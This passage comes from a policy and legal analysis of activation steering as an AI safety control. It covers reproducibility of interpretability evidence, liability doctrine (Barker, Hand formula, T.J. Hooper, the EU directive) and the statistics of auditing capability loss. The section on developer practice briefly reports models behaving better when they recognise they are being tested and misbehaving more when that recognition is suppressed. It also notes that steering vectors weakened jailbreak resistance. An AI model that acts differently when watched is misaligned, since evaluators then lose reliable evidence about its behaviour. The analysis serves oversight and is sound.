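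They also warn against audits that turn into box-ticking. A standard that only required steering would encourage this, because a developer could install a weak vector, show that capability was intact and pass without making the model safer. A standard that set both a minimum safety benefit and a maximum capability loss would be harder to pass this way.

### Could two analysts file the same evidence?

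Steering comes out of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and regulators may hesitate to rely on it if experts can't reproduce each other's findings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested a related technique called circuit discovery, which searches for the small part of a network that produces a given behaviour. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that includes the system's general logic, and a circuit might seem a good way to describe that logic.

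Mahale used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, on one simple task, completing sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The experiment varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method and the measure of success, and took every option from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like those a provider might file, for example that the behaviour comes mostly from early layers and involves many components.

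Two numbers summarise the result. The flip rate F is the chance that two randomly chosen analyses lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that support a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. The modal share π* is the proportion of analyses that support the most common statement. If six of ten analyses support early layers and four support late ones, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53, and π* is 0.6.

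Mahale calls a statement filable if π*, the share of defensible analyses that agree on it, is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreement a regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of analyses must agree. In the experiment, the flip rate F was 73.2% and π* was 41.1%, far below the 80% required. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common located it in late layers. Standardising the measure of success, the most influential analytic choice, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

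Some of this instability comes from the study's design, because circuits varied greatly in size and the statements mentioned size. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. More than half of the 15,840 planned analyses produced no circuit, and the losses were uneven, so one measure of success accounts for 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the planned 25%. Even 27.1% is a lot of disagreement for an official document, but the study covers one small model and one task, so the figure can't be applied to current models.

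The result also applies only indirectly to steering. A circuit is a claim about why a model behaves as it does, and its value depends on the explanation being right. A developer who proposes a steering vector can claim only that, at a given layer and strength, it reduces sycophancy by a certain amount and accuracy by no more than 3 points. Another analyst can test that without agreeing on what the vector represents. Hewitt's vector, which steers for different tasks at different strengths, is a problem for the claim that a direction "is" honesty, but not for a claim about measured effects at one layer and strength.

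Claims about effects also have reproducibility problems. A fifth of the settings that qualified under Raj's 3-point budget no longer met it on new questions, and the choice of judge, prompts and benchmarks could change the result further. A regulator could adapt Mahale's test by listing the defensible ways to measure a vector's benefit and loss, and requiring most of them to support the developer's conclusion. Nobody would then have to decide which way is correct.

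Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a broader remedy that combines a public platform where researchers can post replications and failed results at any time, guidelines that experts refine from what appears there, and a system for tracing each claim back to its evidence and assumptions. To illustrate the problem, they cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and not directly comparable. They don't want the guidelines to become a definitive checklist, and say auditors should not rely on the system until people have tested it in practice.

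Their current guideline for steering warns that steering may work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it, and recommends evaluation on diverse benchmarks. This advice is sensible but not enough, because an auditor could follow it using a varied set of ordinary benchmarks and still miss the weaker resistance to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found.

### What developers do

Developers use steering to test models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes an experiment on evaluation awareness. This is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results are worthless. The researchers suppressed directions linked to this recognition, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often.

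No user receives the steered answers in such a test, so a 10-point loss in capability harms nobody directly. It can still mislead the evaluators, because a steered model might misbehave because its capabilities are impaired rather than because it no longer treats the situation as a test. Steering with random vectors of the same length helps separate these explanations.

No major developer has publicly said that it uses activation steering as a safety control in a live product. A few cases come close. In 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, as a research demonstration. Goodfire offered Auto Steer commercially, but users chose the behaviours, and most of the behaviours in Sprejer and colleagues' study were stylistic. Preventative steering happens during training, and the finished model runs without it.

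Some developers may use steering even though there are no public cases of it. Companies disclose little about how they run their models, and users would see no sign of a fixed vector saved in the weights. But undisclosed use can hardly establish steering as a common practice.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that developers still align models through fine-tuning and the choice of training data, not through interventions based on an understanding of the model's internals. They say interpretability methods have been adopted slowly because the methods require specialist knowledge and access to the weights, researchers often test them on small models and simplified tasks, and prompting and fine-tuning often steer better. Developers have access to their own models' weights, so for them weak performance against the alternatives is probably a more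 important reason than lack of access.

Orgad and colleagues also make the best practical case for using such methods. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new faults, while a targeted change might fix one behaviour quickly and cheaply. A developer that discovered a dangerous habit in a released model could apply a steering vector the same day and remove it once a retrained version was ready. Orgad and colleagues accept that targeted changes are not yet fully practical. Their checklist for useful research requires a method to beat prompting and fine-tuning, hold up across settings, and leave other capabilities intact. Few steering experiments so far would meet all three requirements.

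### Why common practice matters

What developers normally do affects what the law requires of them. Courts consider common practice in liability cases, and Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Activation capping is a fair example of a technique that is at the forefront of research but not generally acknowledged. Published results support it, but they come from tests on open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, and no large developer has reported how it performs for real users.

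Developers have no legal reason to steer while steering lies outside the state of the art, and steering is unlikely to enter the state of the art while no one uses it. This circularity protects a developer that avoids steering because of evidence that it reduces capability, but it would equally protect an industry that had collectively neglected an effective control with few drawbacks.

Technical standards are the most likely way for steering to become a recognised control. The AI Act relies on European standards bodies to turn its general duties into specific requirements, and a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Delays in writing these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A standard could list steering among acceptable controls and prescribe how to test it, which would make steering easier to use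 without requiring anyone to adopt it.

A single developer could also change the situation by using selective steering in a product and publishing the results, including any performance losses. One company's practice would not make the technique generally acknowledged, but other developers would find it much harder to claim that steering a large commercial model is not feasible. They would then need a better reason under Article 9 for leaving it out.

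## Product liability and negligence: whether omitting or using steering can be justified

No court decision or statute appears to address activation steering by name. Anyone who sued because a developer left steering out, or because steering caused an error, would have to rely on general rules that courts developed in cases about cars, machinery and tugboats. These rules are mostly state law in the United States, where an injured person can usually bring a product liability claim, which depends on whether the product was defective, and a negligence claim, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care.

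### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Users may well expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but they have no expectations about its internal computations. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to cases that people can judge from everyday experience. A claim about steering would probably need expert evidence, so the second test matters more.

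That test, called risk-utility, weighs the danger of a design against the drawbacks of changing it. Many states follow a version in section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under that section, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant normally must prove that such an alternative existed.

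Under the official comments on section 2(b), an alternative can count even if no manufacturer has adopted it, so a claimant could propose activation capping. But an alternative that would have prevented the claimant's injury does not count if it would have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere. A steering vector that reduced sycophancy but made the model easier to jailbreak might fail for that reason.

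California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, uses a test from Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), which lists five factors for weighing a design.

| Factor in Barker | What it would mean for steering |
|---|---|
| Gravity of the danger | How much harm the model's bad answers can do |
| Likelihood of the danger | How often the unsteered model gives such answers |
| Mechanical feasibility of a safer design | Whether a vector exists that works on this model |
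| Financial cost of the safer design | Usually small, since vectors are quick to build and cheap to run |
| Adverse consequences to the product and the consumer | Capability loss and other side effects |

Capability loss falls under the last factor. Because steering costs so little money, a dispute about it would mostly be about how much worse the steered model is for everyone else.

Barker also requires the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury. A developer in California who says that steering would have ruined the product therefore needs measurements to support that claim. Under section 2(b), by contrast, the claimant would have to produce evidence that steering was practical.

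### Negligence and the tugs without radios

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for negligence in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If a $1,000 precaution would remove a 1-in-100 chance of losing $500,000, P × L is $5,000 and omitting it is negligent. Steering removes only part of a risk, so P should be the reduction in probability. B should include what users lose when the model gets worse, as well as the developer's costs.

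Developers cannot justify omitting steering simply because nobody else uses it. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

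The facts of the case support steering less than its principle does. Hand found that a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a source of great protection, and a radio doesn't make a tug worse at towing. Steering vectors are also cheap, but they are less reliable, and many of them make the model worse. The precedent fits a selective method with no measurable loss much better than one that applies the same steering to every token.

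A technical standard that listed steering as an accepted control would help a claimant, but probably only to a limited extent. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported decisions and found that following a standard almost never settles a case, and that failing to follow one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts mostly treat standards as evidence, for instance that a safer design was feasible. They also consider whether a standard reflects what people knew at the time, so a standard published in 2027 would be weak evidence about a model released in 2025.

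Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially reluctant to treat AI standards as decisive, because these standards are appearing before engineers have settled practices or much experience of accidents. They had fairly few reported cases to work with, but found the same reluctance in cases ranging from railways to digital platforms. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) puts more weight on industry practice and describes a failure to follow it as strong evidence of negligence. The two accounts are compatible, since strong evidence can still be insufficient. On either account, if steering became industry practice, developers who did not use it would face more risk in court, even without any change in the law.

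### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, and courts have often classified software as a service. The leading decision on chatbots is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), in which a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her design-defect claim. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, the court treated the app as a product so long as the defect arose from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it.

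Lawyers disagree about how much this settled. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents Garcia as extending to chatbots the reasoning, based on a product's function and design, that courts had used for social media platforms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a defence-side article, describes the product question as still open. The court refused to certify an early appeal, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits, so no higher court has reviewed its reasoning.

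Garcia's distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to steering. A claimant would call a missing cap a design flaw, since capping is part of how the system runs and doesn't depend on any particular sentence. The developer would reply that a steering vector exists to change what the model writes, so the complaint is about expression. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because almost every design choice in a chatbot affects its words, and if that made those choices expression, Garcia's design category would be nearly empty. But a missing age check is easier to classify as a design flaw than a model's tendency to agree with people is.

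AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. In May 2026, Google told a California court that the dynamic outputs of chatbots are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If courts agree, the Barker factors would not apply, but plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, which involves a similar weighing of benefits and burdens.

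Congress could settle the question with the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. McCarty wrote in January 2026 that the bill still needed to gain traction (*New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, 2026). It appears to remain a proposal, since legislators kept drafting new liability bills through the autumn. In October 2026 Hawley was promoting a separate measure on attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and a House Democrat released a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier, as Grande reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026).

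Another draft, released by Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026, would excuse claimants from proving a reasonable alternative where a design is "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Claimants in such cases would not need to propose steering as an alternative. A Senate draft reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. Its final wording would determine whether it also displaced the state tort rules described here.

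### What the suits against OpenAI have decided

The suits against OpenAI will probably produce the first detailed rulings on how to design a chatbot safely. In February 2026, the California Superior Court brought related suits together in San Francisco (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). There were twelve at that stage (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). As of 1 December 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026).

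The rulings so far are about procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, proceed with its suit against OpenAI even though his mother's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other. Both suits include strict liability and negligence claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but the judge did not decide whether the design was defective. His reasoning would matter for steering, because a vector that discourages self-harm might do nothing about a user's delusions about someone else.

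OpenAI has also asked courts to dismiss two groups of suits over shootings. In 41 suits over the killings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it argues that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). On 17 December, the judge will hear motions on moving the case to British Columbia and unsealing records. In the Florida suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be a product and that it isn't liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). In late November, it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

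Steering would be relevant to only some of these claims. The main complaint in the Tumbler Ridge suits is that OpenAI didn't alert the police to an account it had already flagged and closed, and steering would not have changed that decision. Steering is much more relevant to the coordinated cases, which allege a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Sycophancy is one of the behaviours researchers have steered most often.

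Claimants suing OpenAI have pointed to the company's own filter or earlier model as an alternative. This is easier to prove than steering because they don't have to persuade a jury that a research technique would have worked. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but began to after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

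Eight state attorneys general also filed suits of a different kind in October 2026. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A developer that advertised steering as a safeguard without disclosing its side effects could face the same charge.

### The case that a developer should have steered

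Suppose a user in distress talks to a chatbot for several hours, and the chatbot's responses gradually depart from its usual manner and encourage self-harm. The user is injured and argues that the developer should have capped the model's activations.

The claimant has a strong argument on feasibility. The developer has the weights and a published method that takes little compute to run, and capping helped when Lu and colleagues replayed a conversation much like this one. Section 2(b) doesn't require an alternative design to be in commercial use, and under The T.J. Hooper it is no defense that no other company caps its model.

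The claimant would then argue that capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no measured capability loss. On that view, the last Barker factor, adverse consequences of the alternative design, would not count against capping, and the burden of precaution (B in the Hand formula) would be only some engineering time. The claimant would add that a system prompt is a poor substitute because users can override it more easily than a steering vector. If the cap interferes with fiction, the developer could switch it off for novelists and leave it on when a user shows signs of distress.

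A developer that added capping after the injury might strengthen the claim against it. Federal courts do not let claimants use later safety improvements to prove a defect, though they may admit evidence of those improvements to show feasibility if the developer disputes it. California's courts have been more permissive in strict product liability cases since Ault v. International Harvester (1974). Developers therefore have some reason to hesitate before using steering as a quick repair for a released model.

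### The developer's answer

The developer would first argue that a suitable steering method was not available when it released the model. Courts judge a design by what was feasible when the company sold the product, and *The Assistant Axis* appeared only in 2026, so it does not help a plaintiff challenge a model released in 2024. Earlier steering methods existed by then, but they generally harmed performance more. This defence weakens with every year, and with every update to a model that the developer still controls.

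The developer can also point to capability loss. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models, so it can say that nobody knows what a cap would do to its own product. It could add that the settings chosen under Raj's 3-point budget lost far more than 3 points on grade-school maths, though a careful expert for the claimant would point out that this result comes from uniform steering. The uncertainty helps the developer under section 2(b) but may hurt it under Barker, because a developer who has to prove that the benefits of leaving the cap out outweigh the risks can't do so by saying that it never measured them.

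The developer would also argue that steering is unreliable. Goyal and Daumé's vectors made models easier to jailbreak, and a cap set in English would affect ordinary replies in other languages. Under the comments on section 2(b), courts should consider such new dangers. They are a good argument against steering that reduces refusals but a weaker one against capping, which pushes a model towards its default character.

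The developer's best argument for omitting steering is probably that less burdensome alternatives were available. If the developer already used a good prompt, fine-tuning or a separate monitor, the claimant has to show that steering would have reduced the risk further, and few experiments have added steering to a commercial model's existing safeguards. A developer who used none of these alternatives cannot make this argument without admitting that it could have taken a reasonable precaution.

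The claimant still has to prove causation, usually on the balance of probabilities. If capping prevents nearly 60% of harmful answers, it would more likely than not have prevented a randomly chosen one, but at Anthropic's figure of roughly 50%, the chance is about even. Neither figure comes from conversations like this one, so an expert would do better to replay the actual messages many times with and without the cap. This test is also imperfect, because a person who received different replies would have written different messages.

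A California law bars developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation on other grounds. On present evidence, a developer with good prompts, safety training and monitoring should defeat a claim based only on its failure to use steering. A developer with a known problem and no safeguard against it would probably lose, though the claimant would have little reason to focus on steering.

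### One million requests

Much depends on capability loss. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests, including 1,000 attacks. If 65% of the attacks succeed, it gives 650 harmful answers, and a control that cuts these by 60% prevents 390. If the control also lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point on the other 999,000 requests, it adds 9,990 errors.

Writing H for the average harm from a harmful answer and E for the average harm from an error, the control is worth using if

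390 × H > 9,990 × E

so H must be about 26 times E. The 65% and 60% are close to the results for capping, but the number of attacks and the 1-point loss are assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harmful answers prevented | Errors added | How many times worse a harmful answer must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 9,990 | 26 |
| No accuracy loss | 390 | 0 | Any harm at all is enough |
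| Accuracy loss of 0.1 points | 390 | 999 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000 | 3,900 | 9,900 | 2.5 |
| The control acts on only 5% of the other requests | 390 | about 500 | 1.3 |
| A prompt with no accuracy loss would prevent 325 | 65 more than the prompt | 9,990 | 154 |

If the control caused no loss in performance, however, preventing even one harmful answer would justify it. Lu and colleagues' tests of capping couldn't rule out a loss of about a point, so their data are compatible with both of the first two rows, and both sides could cite them in court.

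The last row shows why the alternatives matter so much. If a prompt already prevents half of the harmful answers without adding errors, replacing it with steering prevents only 65 more harmful answers and adds all 9,990 errors.

Only some harmful answers are at least 26 times worse than the average error. Suppose one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to a $10 million loss. Each then has an expected cost of $1,000, and preventing 390 of them avoids an expected loss of $390,000. If each error wastes $2 of someone's time, the errors cost about $20,000 in total, and omitting the control is negligent under the Hand formula. Now suppose one error in 200,000 also leads to a $10 million loss, perhaps through a wrong dose. The average error then costs $52 and the errors cost about $519,000 in total, so omitting the control is reasonable. These amounts are invented, but they show that rare, serious errors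 can decide the outcome even when nearly all errors are trivial.

A court would hear the case of one injured person, who might be among the 390 whose harm the control would have prevented. Most of the 9,990 would never sue, because a wrong answer about a film or a spreadsheet rarely injures anyone. Some states limit such claims further. In December 2025, a federal court applying New York law dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because product liability there required physical injury. Liability could therefore push developers towards stronger steering than the calculation supports. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, argues more generally that developers who fear being sued over chatbot advice will restrict useful information.

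### When steering causes the harm

Steering could also injure a user by causing the model to give the wrong dose of a medicine. People have sued over bad medical answers, although the reports don't suggest that steering caused any of them. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medication that kept her alive, as Field reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026).

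Lawsuits over plain factual errors have had mixed results. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relied on its inaccurate mushroom guide and needed liver transplants. In Walters v. OpenAI, a man sued after ChatGPT wrongly linked him to embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because he had not proved that the company was at fault, according to Wilson Sonsini, the firm that defended it. In July 2026, a Delaware court let Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false accusations by its AI proceed, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains. Delaware requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable at that stage, so the ruling doesn't indicate who will win. Walters and Starbuck were also defamation suits, which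 involve different legal tests from claims over defective products.

Steering could make an error easier to sue over. An ordinary error has no single identifiable cause in the model and resembles the one in the mushroom guide. But if an expert can run the same question with and without the steering vector, and the model answers correctly only without it, the claimant can blame a specific design choice. That fits Garcia's requirement that the defect lie in the design. The claimant can also point to the unsteered model, which the developer already had, as an alternative design.

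The developer would reply that courts weigh a design as a whole. If the vector prevented 390 harmful answers and caused few medical errors, most of them minor, the design may pass the risk-utility test even though it injured this user. Basu and colleagues' best triage vector, for example, corrected more misses than it caused, but it also missed hazards for four patients, each of whom could show that the unsteered model would have recognised the danger.

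An overall improvement from steering may not be enough for a defence, because the claimant could propose alternatives other than switching it off, such as weaker steering, a gate trained on medical text, or a monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. A developer would have a reasonable defence if it had compared these options and kept the records, but not if it had checked only multiple-choice scores before selling the model for calculating doses, because those scores have often missed damage elsewhere.

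Keeping records also carries a risk, because a test report showing a 3-point loss proves that the developer could foresee extra errors, and the claimant's lawyers will find it. But published research already makes such losses foreseeable, so a developer who avoided testing would gain very little and give up its best evidence of care.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. The new directive covers software, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not work under it. Information by itself still isn't a product, which leaves some room for a dispute like the one in Garcia. Free and open-source software supplied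 outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for it.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to prove an alternative design. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users and the relevant safety requirements. The directive has no list of factors like Barker's, so it is less clear than in California how courts would weigh capability loss. A developer could argue that people are also entitled to expect correct answers, and that steering would have made the product less safe in that respect.

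Under one further provision, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a competitor's capped model would not prove that a model without steering is defective. But under another, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, for instance through software updates, the court considers its safety up to the moment that control ends. A company that hosts its own chatbot can change the steering at any time, so it can't easily rely on what was normal at launch.

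Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include the steering strengths the developer tried, its benchmark results and any decision to leave steering out. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

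Courts must also help claimants who face excessive difficulty because of technical complexity. If such a claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it, and the company has to rebut the presumption. Claims involving language models are obvious candidates for this rule. In a steering case, the developer would probably respond with paired runs, with and without the vector, to show directly whether it changed the answer.

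Companies can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. A developer that omitted steering can't use the defence to argue that steering was immature, because the defect would be the model's harmful behaviour, which testers can find without knowing how to fix it. If a developer used steering and its side effects caused harm, the published results on maths, jailbreaks and other languages make it difficult to argue that nobody could have discovered those effects.

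The claimant must also have suffered damage that the directive covers: death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. Most of the 9,990 errors in the earlier example would not cause such damage, so European law could create the same incentive for heavy steering as American law.

A company isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement. If the AI Office made a particular steering cap binding and that cap caused a wrong dose, the developer could rely on this exemption. Its case would be much weaker if the commitment specified only a safety result and left the developer to choose the layer, direction and threshold.

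## What an auditor would need to measure

A developer who tells a court or regulator that steering does little damage has to support that claim. Reporting that the loss was "not statistically significant" doesn't support it, because the test may have been too small to detect a real loss. Suppose steering turns 7.5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, a true loss of 5 percentage points. A test of 100 questions would find no significant loss about 64% of the time.

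Drug regulators handle the same problem with non-inferiority tests. A company that wants to replace an established drug with a gentler one must show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin fixed before the trial. Unlike an ordinary test, which assumes no difference until the data show one, a non-inferiority test assumes the new drug is unacceptably worse until the data rule that out. A small or careless study therefore counts against the company that ran it.

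For steering, the margin is the capability-loss budget. The developer passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies within that budget. Raj selected settings by the same rule. The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction, as these invented results for a 3-point margin show.

| Measured loss | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 0.2 to 1.4 | Significant loss | Pass |
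| 2 points | −2 to 6 | No significant loss | Inconclusive |
| 5 points | 3.5 to 6.5 | Significant loss | Fail |

A steering vector with a strength of zero would always pass a test of performance costs, so the auditor also needs a matching test of the safety benefit, with a minimum set in advance.

### How many questions it takes

The auditor should give the same questions to the model with and without steering and compare the results question by question. Let q be the share of questions on which steering changes the result, in either direction, and n the number of questions. If gains and losses balance, the 95% interval extends either side of the measured change by

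1.96 × √(q/n)

With q = 0.10 and n = 1,500, the margin of error is 1.6 points. A developer who measured no loss still couldn't confirm a 1-point budget, because a loss of 1.6 points would remain plausible. To pass, the steered model would have to score at least 0.6 points higher than the unsteered one. If steering does no harm, this would happen by chance only about 23% of the time. Raj used at most 1,500 questions per benchmark, which may largely explain why so few settings met the 1-point budget.

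Statisticians usually want a harmless treatment to pass at least 80% of the time. For a margin of ε, this requires

n = q × (1.96 + 0.84)² / ε²

where 0.84 is the value that gives 80%. With q = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, n is about 7,800.

| Share of results that change | 1-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 440 | 160 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,700 | 630 |

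These numbers are for a true loss of zero. If the true loss is half a point, only half a point of a 1-point margin is left, and the number of questions needed quadruples to about 31,000. A 1-point margin is therefore practical only for tests that are cheap to run and for steering that changes few answers.

Requiring a steering vector to pass several benchmarks makes a harmless vector more likely to fail, without making a harmful one more likely to pass. If a harmless vector has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent benchmarks, it passes all three only about half the time. Raising its chance of passing all three to 80% would take about 11,700 questions per benchmark at the 1-point margin.

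Repeated attempts make it more likely that a vector will pass by chance. A vector whose true loss is exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If the developer adjusts the strength slightly and retests on fresh questions, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of ten such vectors will pass. An auditor should therefore count every attempt.

### What each measure would catch

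| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Saturated for leading models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | Lost facts, severe disturbance | Errors that build up over a long answer | Yes |
| Multi-step maths (GSM8K) | Slips that spoil a chain of reasoning | Damage outside maths | Yes |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | Ignored limits on length or format | Whether the answer is true or useful | Nearly |
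| Long agent tasks | Errors that accumulate over many actions | Small losses, because there are few tasks | Many of the shorter ones |
| Perplexity | Slight disturbance of any kind | Which ability suffered | It has no top score |
| Judged coherence | Garbled or repetitive text | Fluent falsehoods | Yes |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Excess caution | Wrong answers, weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Except on borderline requests |

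A benchmark is saturated when leading models get nearly everything right. It can still reveal a large loss of ability, since the score has plenty of room to fall. But easy questions don't use all of a strong model's ability, so the model might lose the capacity to solve research problems while still answering all the school ones. Saturation also makes the result look more precise. If steering changes only 1% of results, 1,500 questions give a confidence interval of half a point either side. The developer then comfortably meets a 1-point limit on lost performance, even though the test was unlikely to detect a subtle loss.

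An auditor could write harder questions and keep them private, but more results would then change and the test would need more questions. On an existing benchmark, the auditor could record the probability the model gives the right answer, as well as whether the model chose it. A fall from 99% to 70% doesn't change the score, because the model still chooses the right answer, but it shows that steering has made the model less certain of that answer.

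MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, enough to test for a 1-point margin in most cases. GSM8K, a maths test, has 1,319 test problems, which give an interval of about ±1.7 points if steering changes 10% of results. Raj's 64 problems would give ±7.7 points on the same assumption. IFEval, which tests instruction following, has 541 prompts, so a harmless vector would meet even a 3-point margin only about 60% of the time. IFEval also checks only the form of a reply, so a reply with the right number of words can pass without answering the question.

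Steering studies rarely include long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions to finish a piece of work, though these tasks matter most for what developers now sell. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and a single failed step ruins it. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes 82% of tasks. If steering lowers that per-step rate to 99.8%, the model finishes 67%, a loss of 15 percentage points. A typical multiple-choice test would not detect a 0.1-point drop in accuracy. Real agents can notice mistakes and recover, which would shrink the loss.

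Agent tasks are also expensive, and the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so some results would change even if steering did nothing. The auditor should run the unsteered model twice to measure how many do. If 20% of results change between runs, a 3-point margin requires about 1,700 tasks, far more than most agent benchmarks contain. A 5-point margin, which requires about 630, is more realistic. Running the same 50 tasks many times doesn't solve the problem, because it provides little evidence about other tasks.

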